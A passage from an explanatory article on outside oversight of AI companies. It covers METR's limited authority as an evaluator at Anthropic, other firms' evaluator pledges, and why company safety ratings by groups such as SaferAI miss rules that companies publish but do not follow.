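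Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR is there only with Anthropic's permission. METR has some influence because it can publish a complaint if Anthropic withholds information, and Anthropic would look bad if it suddenly sent the team home. But METR cannot order the company to hand over a document or stop a training run. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The new access makes meaningful oversight more realistic.

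Other companies may follow. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and the companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If they all choose METR, its staff will have even less time for each company, and problems it overlooks could go unnoticed across the industry. Anthropic's talks with other evaluators are therefore worth pursuing even if METR does an excellent job.

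### What company ratings can miss

Outside groups can rate companies without anyone's permission, and their ratings put pressure on the companies. The Future of Life Institute has used its index to criticise unclear decision authority in some frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies on risk management, including how they govern it. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and rated every company's risk management weak or worse. Those scores are too old to describe the companies now.

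Such ratings rely mainly on what companies publish or tell the raters, so they are good for finding missing rules, such as a policy that doesn't say who decides. They are much worse for finding rules that a company has but doesn't follow. In early 2026, Anthropic's documents described its biological safeguards in detail, but a rater reading them would have had no way of knowing that the safeguards were off on the contractor platforms. Ratings can also be unfair to a company that does good work but publishes little about it, as the institute's whistleblowing scores show.

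A rater could partly address this problem by giving full marks only for commitments that an outside reviewer has checked. Nearly every company would lose most of its points today, but each would have a reason to commission a compliance review and publish the result.
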